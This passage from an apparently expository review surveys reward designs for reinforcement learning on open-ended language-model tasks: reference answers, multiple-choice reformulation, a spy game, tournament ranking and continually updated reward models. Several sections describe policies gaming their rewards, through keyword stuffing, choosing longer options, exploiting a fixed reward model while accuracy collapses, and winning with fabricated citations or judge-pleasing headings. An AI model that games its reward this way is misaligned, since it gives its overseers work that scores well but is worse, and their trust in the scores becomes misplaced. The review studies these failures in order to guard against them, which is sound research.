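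$$\frac{\text{length of the longest keyword sequence in common}}{\text{length of the longer of the two keyword sequences}}$$

and the content reward is the average over all the key points.

Suppose the question is why bread rises, and the keywords for one point are "yeast", "sugar", "carbon dioxide" and "gluten", in that order. An answer that includes all but "sugar" in the same order scores 3/4. If it also repeats "yeast" three more times, its sequence grows to six keywords and the score drops to 3/6, which discourages keyword stuffing. But an answer with "CO₂" instead of "carbon dioxide" loses credit, and a false statement that yeast does not produce carbon dioxide gets full credit for both terms.

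The program uses three references for each prompt and takes the best score for each key point, to allow for different good answers. GPT-4o-mini also writes short programs that check features such as length and formatting, and these give a separate style reward. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on 10,000 open-ended requests, with reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini. They also tried several other rewards, including RLPR and BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and IFEval.

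| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Checklist with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Reward chain | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLPR beat simple fine-tuning on the same number of references by less than one point, so on open-ended requests its reward improved little on imitation. The reward chain did better and required only 0.71% more computation than training with random rewards. Jiang and colleagues also report that the reward chain kept the policy's outputs diverse.

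However, its average lead over the learned reward model came mostly from IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a model obeys explicit instructions. These two benchmarks accounted for about three-quarters of the lead for the 3B policy and about four-fifths for the 7B policy. Training with programs that check length and formatting would naturally help on such tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, the lead was between 0.8 and 1.6 points. The reward model also had the top score on a popular benchmark at the time, but it may not have been the best one to train with.

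### Missing and mediocre references

All these methods need at least one reference answer for each prompt. Zhou and colleagues call this VeriFree's main limitation and give the example of programming tasks that come with tests but no reference solution. Open-ended tasks may have neither tests nor a reference solution.

Experts could write the references. Each reference could be reused for every attempt at its prompt, but writing one takes longer than grading an attempt. Writing 10,000 essays at three hours each would take 30,000 hours. By comparison, an estimated 25,000 hours of expert grading would recover the whole gain on short stories in Ye and Benton's experiments. A stronger model can write references more cheaply, as GPT-4o-mini did for Jiang and colleagues, but the developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use. Some methods use existing books and papers instead,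 hiding part of a text and training the policy to predict it.

Rewarding the probability of a reference answer can favor weaker work when the reference is worse than the policy's best. Suppose the policy's reasoning leads to a better experiment than the one in a reference research plan. That reasoning makes the reference less probable, so it gets a lower reward than reasoning that leads to the weaker experiment. A judge who compared the two plans could prefer the new one, but a reward for predicting the reference gives no credit for improving on it.

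A policy trained this way may produce answers that are better than the average reference answer. If experts make different mistakes, the policy can't predict each one, so it mostly learns what their answers have in common. But it can predict mistakes that most of the experts share, and training will reinforce them.

References also become outdated as models improve. Developers could replace them with the policy's own best answers, but choosing those answers requires the kind of judgment that rewarding a reference's probability was supposed to avoid.

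## Turning open-ended text into questions with a checkable answer

Another approach leaves the open-ended output ungraded and trains the model on a related task that has a checkable answer. For example, a program can't grade a short story, but it can check whether a model picked the story that readers preferred. Pre-training works similarly, since the model predicts the next token of a text that already contains it. The check is exact but applies only to the related task, so the method works only if training on that task also makes the model better at the original one.

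### Picking the better response

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, started with about 20,000 preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. They turned each pair into a question with two options. In one example, a user consults an expert on modern history. One reply opens with the claim that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job, and the other with an account of the terrorist attacks. The policy reasons about the two replies and answers A or B, and a program compares the letter with the key. The options are in random order, so the policy cannot infer the answer from their position.

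When the policy trained only on these questions, its responses became very short. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second objective, with a weight of 0.1, in which the policy wrote full responses to ordinary prompts and a learned reward model scored them. These prompts were a 5% sample of a larger collection. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without reinforcement learning, by making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

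| Training | Average of seven benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Creative Writing V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 15.5 | 55.6 |
| DPO on the same pairs | 33.8 | 17.9 | 58.3 |
| Reward model, prompts from the pairs | 33.9 | 21.5 | 63.8 |
| Multiple choice, plus 5% of those prompts | 35.6 | 25.1 | 68.5 |
| Reward model, general prompts | 37.5 | 28.8 | 69.5 |
| Multiple choice, plus 5% of the general prompts | 40.8 | 39.4 | 75.7 |

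With general prompts, the mixture beat ordinary reward-model training by 3.3 points on average. Nearly three-quarters of that lead came from AlpacaEval and Creative Writing, so the mixture improved open-ended responses as well as the following of checkable instructions.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the multiple-choice questions. The two mixtures use the same questions and differ only in the small sample of ordinary prompts, yet their averages are 5.2 points apart, more than either mixture's lead over the reward model. A run trained on the small sample alone would help separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

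The lead over reward-model training also varied between models. It was 2.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Llama. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, it was only 0.5 points, and the mixture did worse than the reward model on AlpacaEval.

### What guessing does to the reward

A policy that knows nothing about a question still picks the right option half the time when there are two options, and a quarter of the time when there are four. Each lucky guess is a false positive, because it rewards reasoning that did not find the answer. If the policy works out the answer in a fraction *k* of its attempts and guesses among *m* options in the rest, its pass rate is

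$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

The table shows the effect when the policy works out the answer 20% of the time. The last column is instead for a policy that can only guess, and gives the share of groups of 16 attempts that contain both passes and failures.

| Options | Pass rate | Share of passes that are lucky | Mixed groups when the policy only guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 67% | over 99.9% |
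| 4 | 40% | 50% | 99% |
| 9 | 29% | 31% | 85% |

Lucky guesses are random errors, so they weaken the signal without reversing it, as a noisy verifier does in mathematics. But the last column shows a problem that free-form mathematics largely avoids. When a free-form problem is far too hard, all 16 attempts fail and the policy learns nothing from it, whereas on a two-option question about eight attempts pass by luck. GRPO then gives the passing attempts an advantage of about +1 and the failing ones about −1.

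Filtering by difficulty doesn't remove these questions. Zhang and colleagues discarded questions that the model answered correctly more than 85% of the time, but when the model only guesses, its success rate is near 50%, so the question stays in.

Other errors follow a pattern. If the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer, the policy can beat random guessing by always picking the longer one. Shuffling the options doesn't prevent this, and the training reward would rise even if the policy were not learning to judge quality.

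### Hiding a step of the reasoning

Adding answer options lowers the score a model can expect from guessing. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, used nine options. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, took a text, hid an important passage and wrote false alternatives in a similar style. One text explains why a copper sulfate solution turns dark blue when ammonia is added. The hidden passage gives the reaction in which ammonia and water form ammonium and hydroxide, and the alternatives are reactions with the wrong products.

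This method uses text that RLVR normally has to leave out, such as proofs from a mathematics olympiad forum, long textbook answers and programming problems without tests. It produced more than 700,000 questions.

Lu and colleagues tested other formats on their mathematics questions. With three options, most questions were too easy, because the model looked for flaws in the alternatives instead of working out the missing step. With nine options, over 70% of questions had both successful and failed attempts. They also tried having the model write the missing step, with a language model as the judge. The model could then no longer succeed by picking an option at random, but more than 83% of the questions had no successful attempts, largely because the model solved the whole problem instead of filling in the missing step.

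They then used the questions to continue training models that had stopped improving on existing RLVR data. Adding the new questions raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average science score by 3.5 points, compared with 0.1 points for more training on the old data alone. In mathematics, the gains were 2.7 and 0.6 points, respectively. Most of the tests were not multiple choice, so the model had learned more than how to pick options.

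But all the tests had checkable answers. Although the training texts included whole proofs, Lu and colleagues did not test whether the model wrote better proofs. They also made about 180,000 questions from web pages on cybersecurity. Training on these questions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on three tests from 74.6% to 79.0%. More than three-quarters of that gain came from one multiple-choice test, so much of it may be specific to the format.

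In *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the same format to medicine. They mixed the medical questions with general reasoning tasks to keep their models from losing the ability to write free-form answers. Adding English medical questions to the general tasks raised the average score on English medical tests by 5.0 points for a small Llama model but by only 0.8 points for a Qwen model of similar size.

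In *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, Wang, Gao and Ke (2025) used tasks without answer options. In one version, the policy fills in hidden formulas or steps, and a program scores how well its answers match the originals. In another, the policy puts shuffled steps back in order, and the reward is the share of steps it returns to their original positions.

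Suppose a proof has four steps. The order 1, 3, 2, 4 earns 0.5, even if the proof works with steps 2 and 3 in either order. The order 2, 3, 4, 1 earns nothing, although steps 2, 3 and 4 are still in sequence. Guessing earns some reward here too, since a random order gets 0.25 on average.

After this stage, Wang, Gao and Ke trained the policy with ordinary RLVR. The policy's single-attempt accuracy on mathematics problems was 9.9% higher, in relative terms, than with RLVR alone. The evidence covers only problems with checkable final answers.

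### Predicting the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata applied the idea to fiction in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025). They took 30 novels published in or after 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them, and used 22 for training. For each chapter, the policy receives the previous chapter, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, a sketch of the whole plot and a short synopsis of what happens next. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter.

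A frozen copy of the original model then measures how much the plan helps it to predict the chapter that the novelist wrote. The measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing at each point. The improvement from a plan is

$$I = \left(1 - \frac{\text{perplexity with the plan}}{\text{perplexity without it}}\right) \times 100$$

A plan that reduces perplexity from 20 to 19.7 improves it by 1.5% and earns a reward of 0.9. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above that. The method resembles rewarding the probability of a reference answer, except that the policy writes only the plan and a fixed model does the predicting.

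Gains on this proxy reward were small. For science fiction, the plans of a trained 7-billion-parameter model reduced perplexity by 1.68% on average, compared with 0.68% for the untrained model's plans. For historical fiction, the trained model's plans reduced it by 0.60%, while the untrained model's plans increased it by 0.33%.

To measure the effect on writing, Gurung and Lapata had the frozen model write chapters from the plans. People who worked in creative writing compared the chapters in pairs, with 20 judgments for each comparison. A reader had an estimated 76.5% chance of preferring a chapter based on a trained plan to one written without a plan, and a 64.7% chance of preferring it to one based on an untrained plan.

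Only the second figure isolates the effect of training, and it is weak evidence. If readers had no preference, the trained version would still win at least 13 of 20 judgments about 13% of the time. With a smaller 3-billion-parameter model, readers preferred the untrained version's plans for creativity and language.

The proxy reward also had only a weak rank correlation with readers' preferences, 0.33 across 60 comparisons. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) later used the same task and reward, so the weak correlation matters beyond one experiment.

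The task is also less open-ended than writing a novel, because the model works from a synopsis drawn from the real book, so the novelist has already decided what happens. Readers in early trials still almost always preferred the real chapter to the model's.

### A game with a hidden spy

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, based their method on the party game *Who Is the Spy?* They call the general approach reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR). A round of the game runs as follows:

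1. The program picks a writing prompt and secretly makes one of five players the spy. Language models play all five parts.
2. Four players receive the whole prompt. The spy receives it with a continuous stretch, 20% of the text, masked. (The instructions printed in the paper instead tell players that the spy sees nothing.)
3. Each player writes a story of 300 to 500 words.
4. Each player reads all the stories and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.
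5. The program compares the votes with its record of who the spy was.

A voter gets a reward of 1 for identifying the spy and 0 otherwise. Writers lose reward when they attract votes. If the spy receives *m*ₛ votes, player *j* of the other four receives *m*ⱼ, and those four average *m̄*, then

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta\,(m_s - \bar{m}), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_s - \bar{m}) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar{m})$$

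where β and λ are fixed weights. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes and one other player gets two. The spy's reward is −2.5, the other suspect's is −0.875, and the remaining three players get +1.125 each. The five rewards add up to zero. Before the update, the program subtracts the usual reward for each role, since the spy has a harder job.

Only the voters' reward is checkable. The writers' reward depends on how the voters vote, and a comment in the paper's algorithm labels it "non-verifiable". The voters' instructions are to look for stories that are off-theme, shallow, poorly constructed or unoriginal, so a language model still judges the writing, as in self-judgment.

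The game prevents the collapse in which a model judging its own work always says yes, because the writers' rewards add up to zero and the voters earn nothing for a wrong accusation.

Identifying the spy reveals who lacked information, which is not quite the same as who wrote badly. For a summary of a long report, the two are close, because a summary written from an incomplete report will probably miss something. For a story, a player who has the full prompt but interprets it unusually could be mistaken for the spy, so training might discourage originality.

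Wang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and compared its stories with those of the untrained model and two other methods. Ten PhD students ranked the stories without knowing which model wrote them. They ranked the trained model's story above the untrained model's for 80.0% of the prompts in one set and 85.0% in another. For novelty alone, the figures were 80.0% and 84.5%. The students judged each model by one story at a time, so these rankings don't show whether the trained model's stories had become more alike.

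In GPT-4o's comparisons on the first set of prompts, the model trained with the game also won 59.3% of the time against a model trained on rubric scores from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 48.9% of the time against one trained on rubric scores from GPT-4o. Training with the game therefore worked about as well as training with a strong outside judge, without the roughly $900 that GPT-4o's grading cost. However, the rubric runs lasted only 50 iterations, while the standard run of the game lasted 100.

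### Who decided the right answer

In each design, the check is only as reliable as the answer key. For the multiple-choice pairs, the key records which response a person or model preferred. Zhang and colleagues name the datasets but don't say who made the judgments. If readers disagree about a pair, as the experts in *GDPval* often did, the program consistently rewards whichever side's preference is in the key. Multiple choice moves the judgment from the training run to data preparation, so any errors in it are built into the answer key.

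In *Golden Goose*, the right option comes from the original text, but GPT-5 chooses what to hide and writes the alternatives. If an alternative would also fit, the program still marks it wrong. Park and colleagues added a check that the hidden passage appears word for word in the text shown to the question-writing model. This confirms where the answer came from, but not that it is true or that the alternatives are false.

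For the novels, the answer key is the chapter the novelist wrote, which is one of many that could have followed. As with other reference answers, a plan for a better chapter may score lower than a plan for the published one. The spy game has the most objective key, because the program chose the spy at random, but that key doesn't directly measure quality.

### Recognising good work and producing it

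Training a policy on two-option questions rewards reasoning that leads to the correct option. It never rewards the sentences of a story, so the policy's writing can improve only through changes to weights used for both answering questions and writing stories.

Some evidence suggests that this happens. Lu and colleagues' models got better at writing out solutions and programs after practising choosing between options. Zhang and colleagues' mixture improved open-ended responses much more than DPO did, although both learned from the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues think the policy learned by working out why one response is better instead of imitating it. But the mixture also used a reward model to score full responses, which DPO lacked, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning to recognise better responses.

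The spy game is a more direct test because recognising and producing are separate stages. With mathematics problems used instead of stories, Qwen3-4B started at 68.2% on MATH-500. Its score rose to 69.2% after training only the voters, 72.3% after training only the writers with the voters frozen, and 79.5% after alternating between the two. Learning to recognise weak work hardly improved the model's own work, but it made the votes a much better reward for training the writers.

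This test covers only mathematics, and the starting score is suspiciously low. Wang, Shi and colleagues list Qwen3-4B-Instruct in their settings, and Lu and colleagues report that this model scores 94.7% on problems from the same collection. A short limit on answer length might explain the gap. If so, part of the gain could come from the model learning to finish within the limit.

Training on one kind of writing modestly improved another. A model trained on the game with summaries won 59.1% of story comparisons against the untrained model. A model trained on mathematics won only 40.9%, so its stories had apparently become worse. Training on a checkable task seems to help most when the task requires the kind of writing people want.

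## Ranking a model's attempts against each other in tournaments

A multiple-choice question about two responses rewards the policy for recognising the better one. Training can also reward the policy for writing better responses, by having a judge compare the policy's attempts at the same prompt and reinforcing the winners. This suits GRPO, which uses only the differences between those attempts' rewards.

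### Scores that crowd together

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring attempts one at a time works badly once the policy is good, a problem they call discriminative collapse. The policy's attempts at a prompt become similar, so their scores fall in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When a judge scored the same attempts repeatedly, one attempt's scores varied about as much as the scores of different attempts did.

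Suppose the true quality of the attempts in a group has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.02. Noise then makes up 14% of the variance in the scores. If the policy improves until the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.01, noise makes up 80%. GRPO's rescaling keeps the advantages as large as before, but they now mostly reflect noise. Low reward variance also slowed training with learned reward models.

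Scoring responses separately often produces ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs received the same score. GPT-5 also directly compared 3,662 pairs that it had scored as tied even though one response was better. It picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was 78.5% accurate, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A stronger judge doesn't necessarily give better scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two language-model judges on descriptions from a task with a known reward. The stronger judge was 1.4 points more accurate than the weaker one at ranking the descriptions, but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring them. It gave so many extreme scores that half the pairs tied, while only 2.7% tied in its rankings.

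Judging a group of responses together also gives steadier rewards, though not necessarily more accurate ones. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), which used reasoning questions that combine text with other media, ranking the responses jointly cut the variance of repeated rewards from 0.026 to 0.016.

### Seeding and elimination

If the judge compares every pair of 16 attempts at a prompt, it makes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons. Single elimination takes only 15, because each comparison removes one attempt until one remains.

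Elimination saves comparisons but makes the ranking less accurate. Even with a judge that never errs, it reliably identifies only the best attempt. Seven of the other 15 attempts are in the best one's half of the draw, so the second-best has a 47% chance of meeting the best before the final. It has a 7% chance of losing to the best in the first round and finishing among the eight first-round losers.

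ArenaRL reduces this problem by seeding the draw:

1. The policy writes one attempt by always taking the most probable next token, and 15 more by random sampling.
2. The judge compares each of the 15 with the first attempt, which serves as an anchor. The scores from these matches give a provisional order.
3. In the elimination rounds, the top seed meets the bottom seed, and so on, so strong attempts should meet late.
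4. The final ranking depends on how far each attempt got. Average scores from the matches separate attempts that went out in the same round.

Seeding adds 15 matches, for a total of 30. The judge runs each match twice, with the order of the attempts swapped, so each prompt takes 60 judge calls. Comparing all pairs this way would take 240 calls, and scoring each attempt separately would take 16.

Under step 4, scores still determine the order of the bottom eight places. But the judge sees two attempts when it gives these scores, and every attempt has faced the same anchor, so the scores should be easier to compare than if each attempt were judged alone.

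Zhang and colleagues trained a travel-planning model with five formats, using eight attempts per prompt. The last column shows how often the trained model's plans beat a fixed set of baseline plans. Before reinforcement learning, the figure was 16.4%.

| Format | Matches for 8 attempts | Matches for 16 | Win rate after training with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single elimination | 7 | 15 | not tested |
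| Anchor comparisons only | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (attempts with equal records meet) | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination came within 0.4 points of comparing every pair of attempts, with half as many matches. Comparing each attempt only with the anchor did worse, probably because this hardly distinguishes two attempts that both beat the anchor easily. The best evidence for seeding is that seeded elimination beat double elimination by 2.3 points with the same number of matches, but the two formats differ in more than their seeding.

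### From places to advantages

ArenaRL turns the ranking of *N* attempts into evenly spaced rewards:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{place}_i}{N-1}$$

where the winner's place is 0. With 16 attempts, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.307. After GRPO's normalisation, the winner has an advantage of +1.63, the runner-up +1.41 and the last attempt −1.63.

These numbers are the same for every prompt, so scores that are close together can't produce ties or shrink the signal. But ranking also discards how much the attempts differ. If all 16 are equally good, their order is random, but the update is still at full strength.

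### Travel plans and research reports

The travel requests combine budgets, time limits and personal preferences, and the model can search maps, routes and tickets. The research requests require web searches and a long written answer. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 2,600 examples for each domain, then applied reinforcement learning with Qwen3-Max as the judge. For the tests, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4 compared the trained models' outputs with those of strong proprietary models. They also trained and tested models on general writing. GSPO, in the table, is a variant of GRPO.

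| Training | Travel: win rate | Research: answers completed | Research: win rate when completed | Writing: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 16.4% | 32% | 16.7% | 72.2 |
| GRPO with separate scores | 16.4% | 17% | 25.2% | 73.6 |
| GSPO with separate scores | 17.2% | 21% | 25.2% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 99% | 64.3% | 80.3 |

Comparison may not explain all of this lead. ArenaRL's judge read the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, while the judge in the scored runs read only the answer. The extra information could matter a lot in research, where most of the other models' attempts ran out of space before producing an answer. Qwen3-Max was also the training judge as well as one of the two evaluators. Human evaluators agreed with the automatic verdicts 73.9% of the time, which makes it less likely that the gains come only from matching one judge's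 preferences.

Part of the travel result comes from the number of attempts per prompt. The win rate was 20.8% with two attempts, 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16.

### Repeating a random draw

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison because its scored and ranked runs used the same judge and rubrics and differed only in how they turned the judge's verdicts into rewards. The runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports, with eight attempts per prompt.

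The method shuffles eight attempts into a single-elimination tournament and gives one point for each win, so the winner gets three points and the four first-round losers get none. It then repeats the tournament with a new draw and adds up the points. A good attempt that meets the best one in the first round will probably have an easier opponent next time.

The table shows results after the first pass through the training data. The last column comes from a judge that was not used in training.

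| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Score from training judge | Score from other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 hours | 39.0 | 29.3 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.3 | 35.5 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.4 | 38.6 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.3 | 43.1 |

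The differences between the tournament settings are probably mostly chance, since each result comes from a single training run. Four tournaments did worse than three according to the training judge, although extra tournaments should make the ranking more reliable. After the second pass, four tournaments scored 55.0 and three scored 47.8, while the best method that scored attempts separately had reached 50.7.

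The advantage of tournaments over separate scores is more convincing, because the other judge rated every tournament run in the table higher than every run that used separate scores. The advantage was much smaller on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, where the tournament runs scored 51.1 to 52.5 and the best run that used separate scores reached 50.6.

A single tournament needs fewer judge calls than separate scoring, but training took five times as long. The judge has to read two long reports in each call, and later rounds can't start until earlier ones finish. *RankBuffer* (2026) avoids most of the waiting by keeping some earlier responses to each prompt, ordered from worst to best. The judge places each new attempt among them with one call, and all these calls can run at once. It then ranks new attempts against each other only if they fall in the same place in that order.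 This method performed nearly as well as the strongest ranking method in the study and used less than half as many judge tokens.

The same study suggests that scoring attempts separately provides most of the benefit. Training Qwen3-8B with separate scores and GRPO raised its average on four benchmarks from 35.0 to 53.1, about four-fifths of the gain from RankBuffer, which raised it to 57.3. The same model supplied the rewards and judged all four benchmarks, so both gains may be inflated.

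### Correcting for order and length

Language-model judges often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) deal with this position bias by discarding inconsistent verdicts. They split each group of responses into random pairs and have the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the judge chooses the same response twice, that response gets a positive reward and the other a negative one. If it changes its choice, they exclude both responses from the update.

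Eight attempts make four pairs, and at two judge calls per pair this takes eight calls, as many as scoring each attempt separately. But each attempt's reward depends on a single opponent, so a good attempt paired with an excellent one can get a lower reward than a poor attempt paired with a worse one.

Swapping the order of two responses doesn't correct a preference for longer ones, because their lengths stay the same. Cao and colleagues therefore multiply each winner's reward by the length of the shortest winner in the group, divided by that winner's own length. If two winners have 200 and 400 words, the longer one gets half as much reward. This discourages padding but also penalises a response that needed the extra words.

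On role-playing, where a model answers in character, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the pairwise reward alone gave an average of 4.23 on three measures, compared with 4.06 for GRPO with ordinary scores. Both methods made the responses less varied. The responses formed an average of 3.28 clusters of similar meaning before training, 1.98 after GRPO and 1.84 after training with the pairwise reward. Adding a separate reward for diversity to the pairwise reward raised the number of clusters to 2.27 but lowered the role-playing average to 4.17.

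### A fixed opponent

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training a large open model by comparing each of its responses with a fixed reference response instead of with its other attempts. A reward model generates reasoning about the two responses and outputs a confidence that the new one is better. Excessive length lowers this confidence. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the confidence into a win rate, which is used as the reward.

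This method needs one comparison per response. StepFun samples eight responses to each of 512 prompts for its preference training, which makes 4,096 comparisons. Comparing every pair of responses to the same prompt would take 14,336.

A fixed opponent also makes progress visible. If the average win rate rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the policy has improved in the reward model's judgment, whereas the average reward in ArenaRL is always 0.5. But once the policy beats the reference nearly every time, the win rates crowd together near 1, the original problem returns, and developers need a better reference.

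### Bad winners, circular preferences and shared bias

A tournament produces a winner even when every attempt is bad. If all 16 research reports contain invented citations, the one with the most convincing fake citations may win and get an advantage of +1.63, the same as an excellent report would get for winning. A rule outside the comparison can prevent this. StepFun gives no reward to responses with fabricated citations or overconfident claims, whatever their win rate.

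Ranking bad attempts can still be useful when some are less bad than others. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the travel task without fine-tuning it first. They report results for only one type of request, searches for nearby places, on which the model's score rose from 0 to a peak of 71% after 160 steps. A pass-or-fail check that rejected every early attempt would have produced no update.

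Preferences can also be circular. Suppose a judge chooses whichever of two travel plans is better on at least two of three criteria, and ranks three plans like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Comfort | B | C | A |
| Sights | C | A | B |

Travel plan A beats B on price and sights, B beats C on price and comfort, and C beats A on comfort and sights. If every plan is compared with every other, each wins once, so the rewards are equal and the update is zero. An elimination tournament still produces a winner, but which plan wins depends on the draw. Averaging over many random draws would even out the rewards, but no ranking can agree with all three comparisons.

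Repeated comparisons average out random errors, but not a bias that affects every comparison. If the judge always picks the report with more headings, nine verdicts will all agree and be no more accurate than one. A slight bias matters most in close matches, because little else separates the attempts. As the policy's attempts become more alike, a preference for headings could decide more of the matches, and the policy could exploit it, as policies have exploited judges that grade with rubrics.

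Comparison largely removes the need for a calibrated scale and can reduce the noise, so both obstacles seem avoidable, but it doesn't change the judge's preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that tournaments don't eliminate the judge's errors or identify specific factual mistakes, and they suggest adding fact checks. StepFun tries to improve the preferences themselves. While training its reward model, it uses a second model to penalise correct verdicts that rest on faulty reasoning. In a 200-step trial, this improved the policy's results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

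## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

Ranking attempts against each other does not change the judge's preferences, so the policy can still learn to exploit them. Developers can instead keep correcting the reward model as the policy changes. Ye and Benton did this with expert critiques of stories and research plans. Other methods use cheaper corrections from a rule-based checker, a collection of expert work, retrieved documents or another language model.

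### Why a fixed reward model goes out of date

A reward model is trained on a set of responses, and its scores are most reliable for similar ones. As the policy trains, it moves towards whatever responses score highest. Some of these are better than the old ones, but others score well only because the reward model was trained on few responses like them. This mismatch between the responses a reward model was trained on and the ones it scores is called distribution shift.

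A style that the reward model overrates may be rare at first and then spread, as with the planted keywords in mathematics. A fixed test set of ordinary answers won't reveal the problem, because the reward model still scores those answers as accurately as before.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two further ways a fixed reward can fail. The policy may start writing responses with merits or faults that the reward doesn't measure. Scores may also become too similar to distinguish the attempts in a group, which is the problem tournaments address.

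### Cooper and its source of fresh labels

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared a fixed reward model with one they updated at every training step. They trained two small policies on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The reward model received a reference answer along with each response.

With the fixed reward model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached about 58% on MATH-500. Around step 120, its accuracy dropped below 52% while the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. The table shows the final results, with averages over five mathematics tests.

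| Reward | Qwen: MATH-500 | Qwen: average | Llama-3.2-1B: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.6% | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.7% | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.6% | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Updated reward model | 58.1% | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper gives 38.9% as the Qwen average for the fixed reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.)

The fresh training labels came from Math-Verify, the rule-based checker in the table. For each problem, the update works like this:

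1. Math-Verify identifies the rollouts with a correct answer, and the program picks one at random as the good example.
2. An assistant model rewrites that rollout so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts the result, the assistant tries again.
3. The reward model trains to score the original above the rewritten version.

If no rollout passes, the program skips the problem. The assistant is a copy of the policy's starting model, so it adds no knowledge from a stronger model.

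This procedure makes good use of an imperfect checker. On a set of 1,098 answers, Math-Verify accepted only 63% of the correct ones, but 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. Because 28% of the answers it rejected were also correct, rejected rollouts would have been unreliable as bad examples. The rewritten version also keeps much of the original's style, which presumably trains the reward model to score the answer and ignore style.

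The updated reward model's accuracy on that benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout training. The fixed reward model scored 89.4% before training and, since it never changed, would have scored the same after the policy learned to exploit it. The benchmark barely distinguished a reward model that worked from one that failed, because it contained other models' answers instead of the policy's.

Cooper's advantage over the rule-based checker was only half a point for each policy. A developer with such a checker could train on its results directly. The experiment shows that reliable fresh labels can keep a learned reward usable, but not where those labels would come from in open-ended work. Hong and colleagues list this dependence on a checker among their method's limitations. They suggest that the approach could extend to any field with partial verification, but checking the dates in an essay,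 for example, would teach the reward model only about dates.

### A critic that learns from expert work

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use a collection of expert answers instead of a checker. In their method, RARO, one language model plays both the policy and a critic. The critic sees the policy's answer beside an expert's answer to the same question. It reasons about the two, then either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. On mathematics, the rewards were:

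| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

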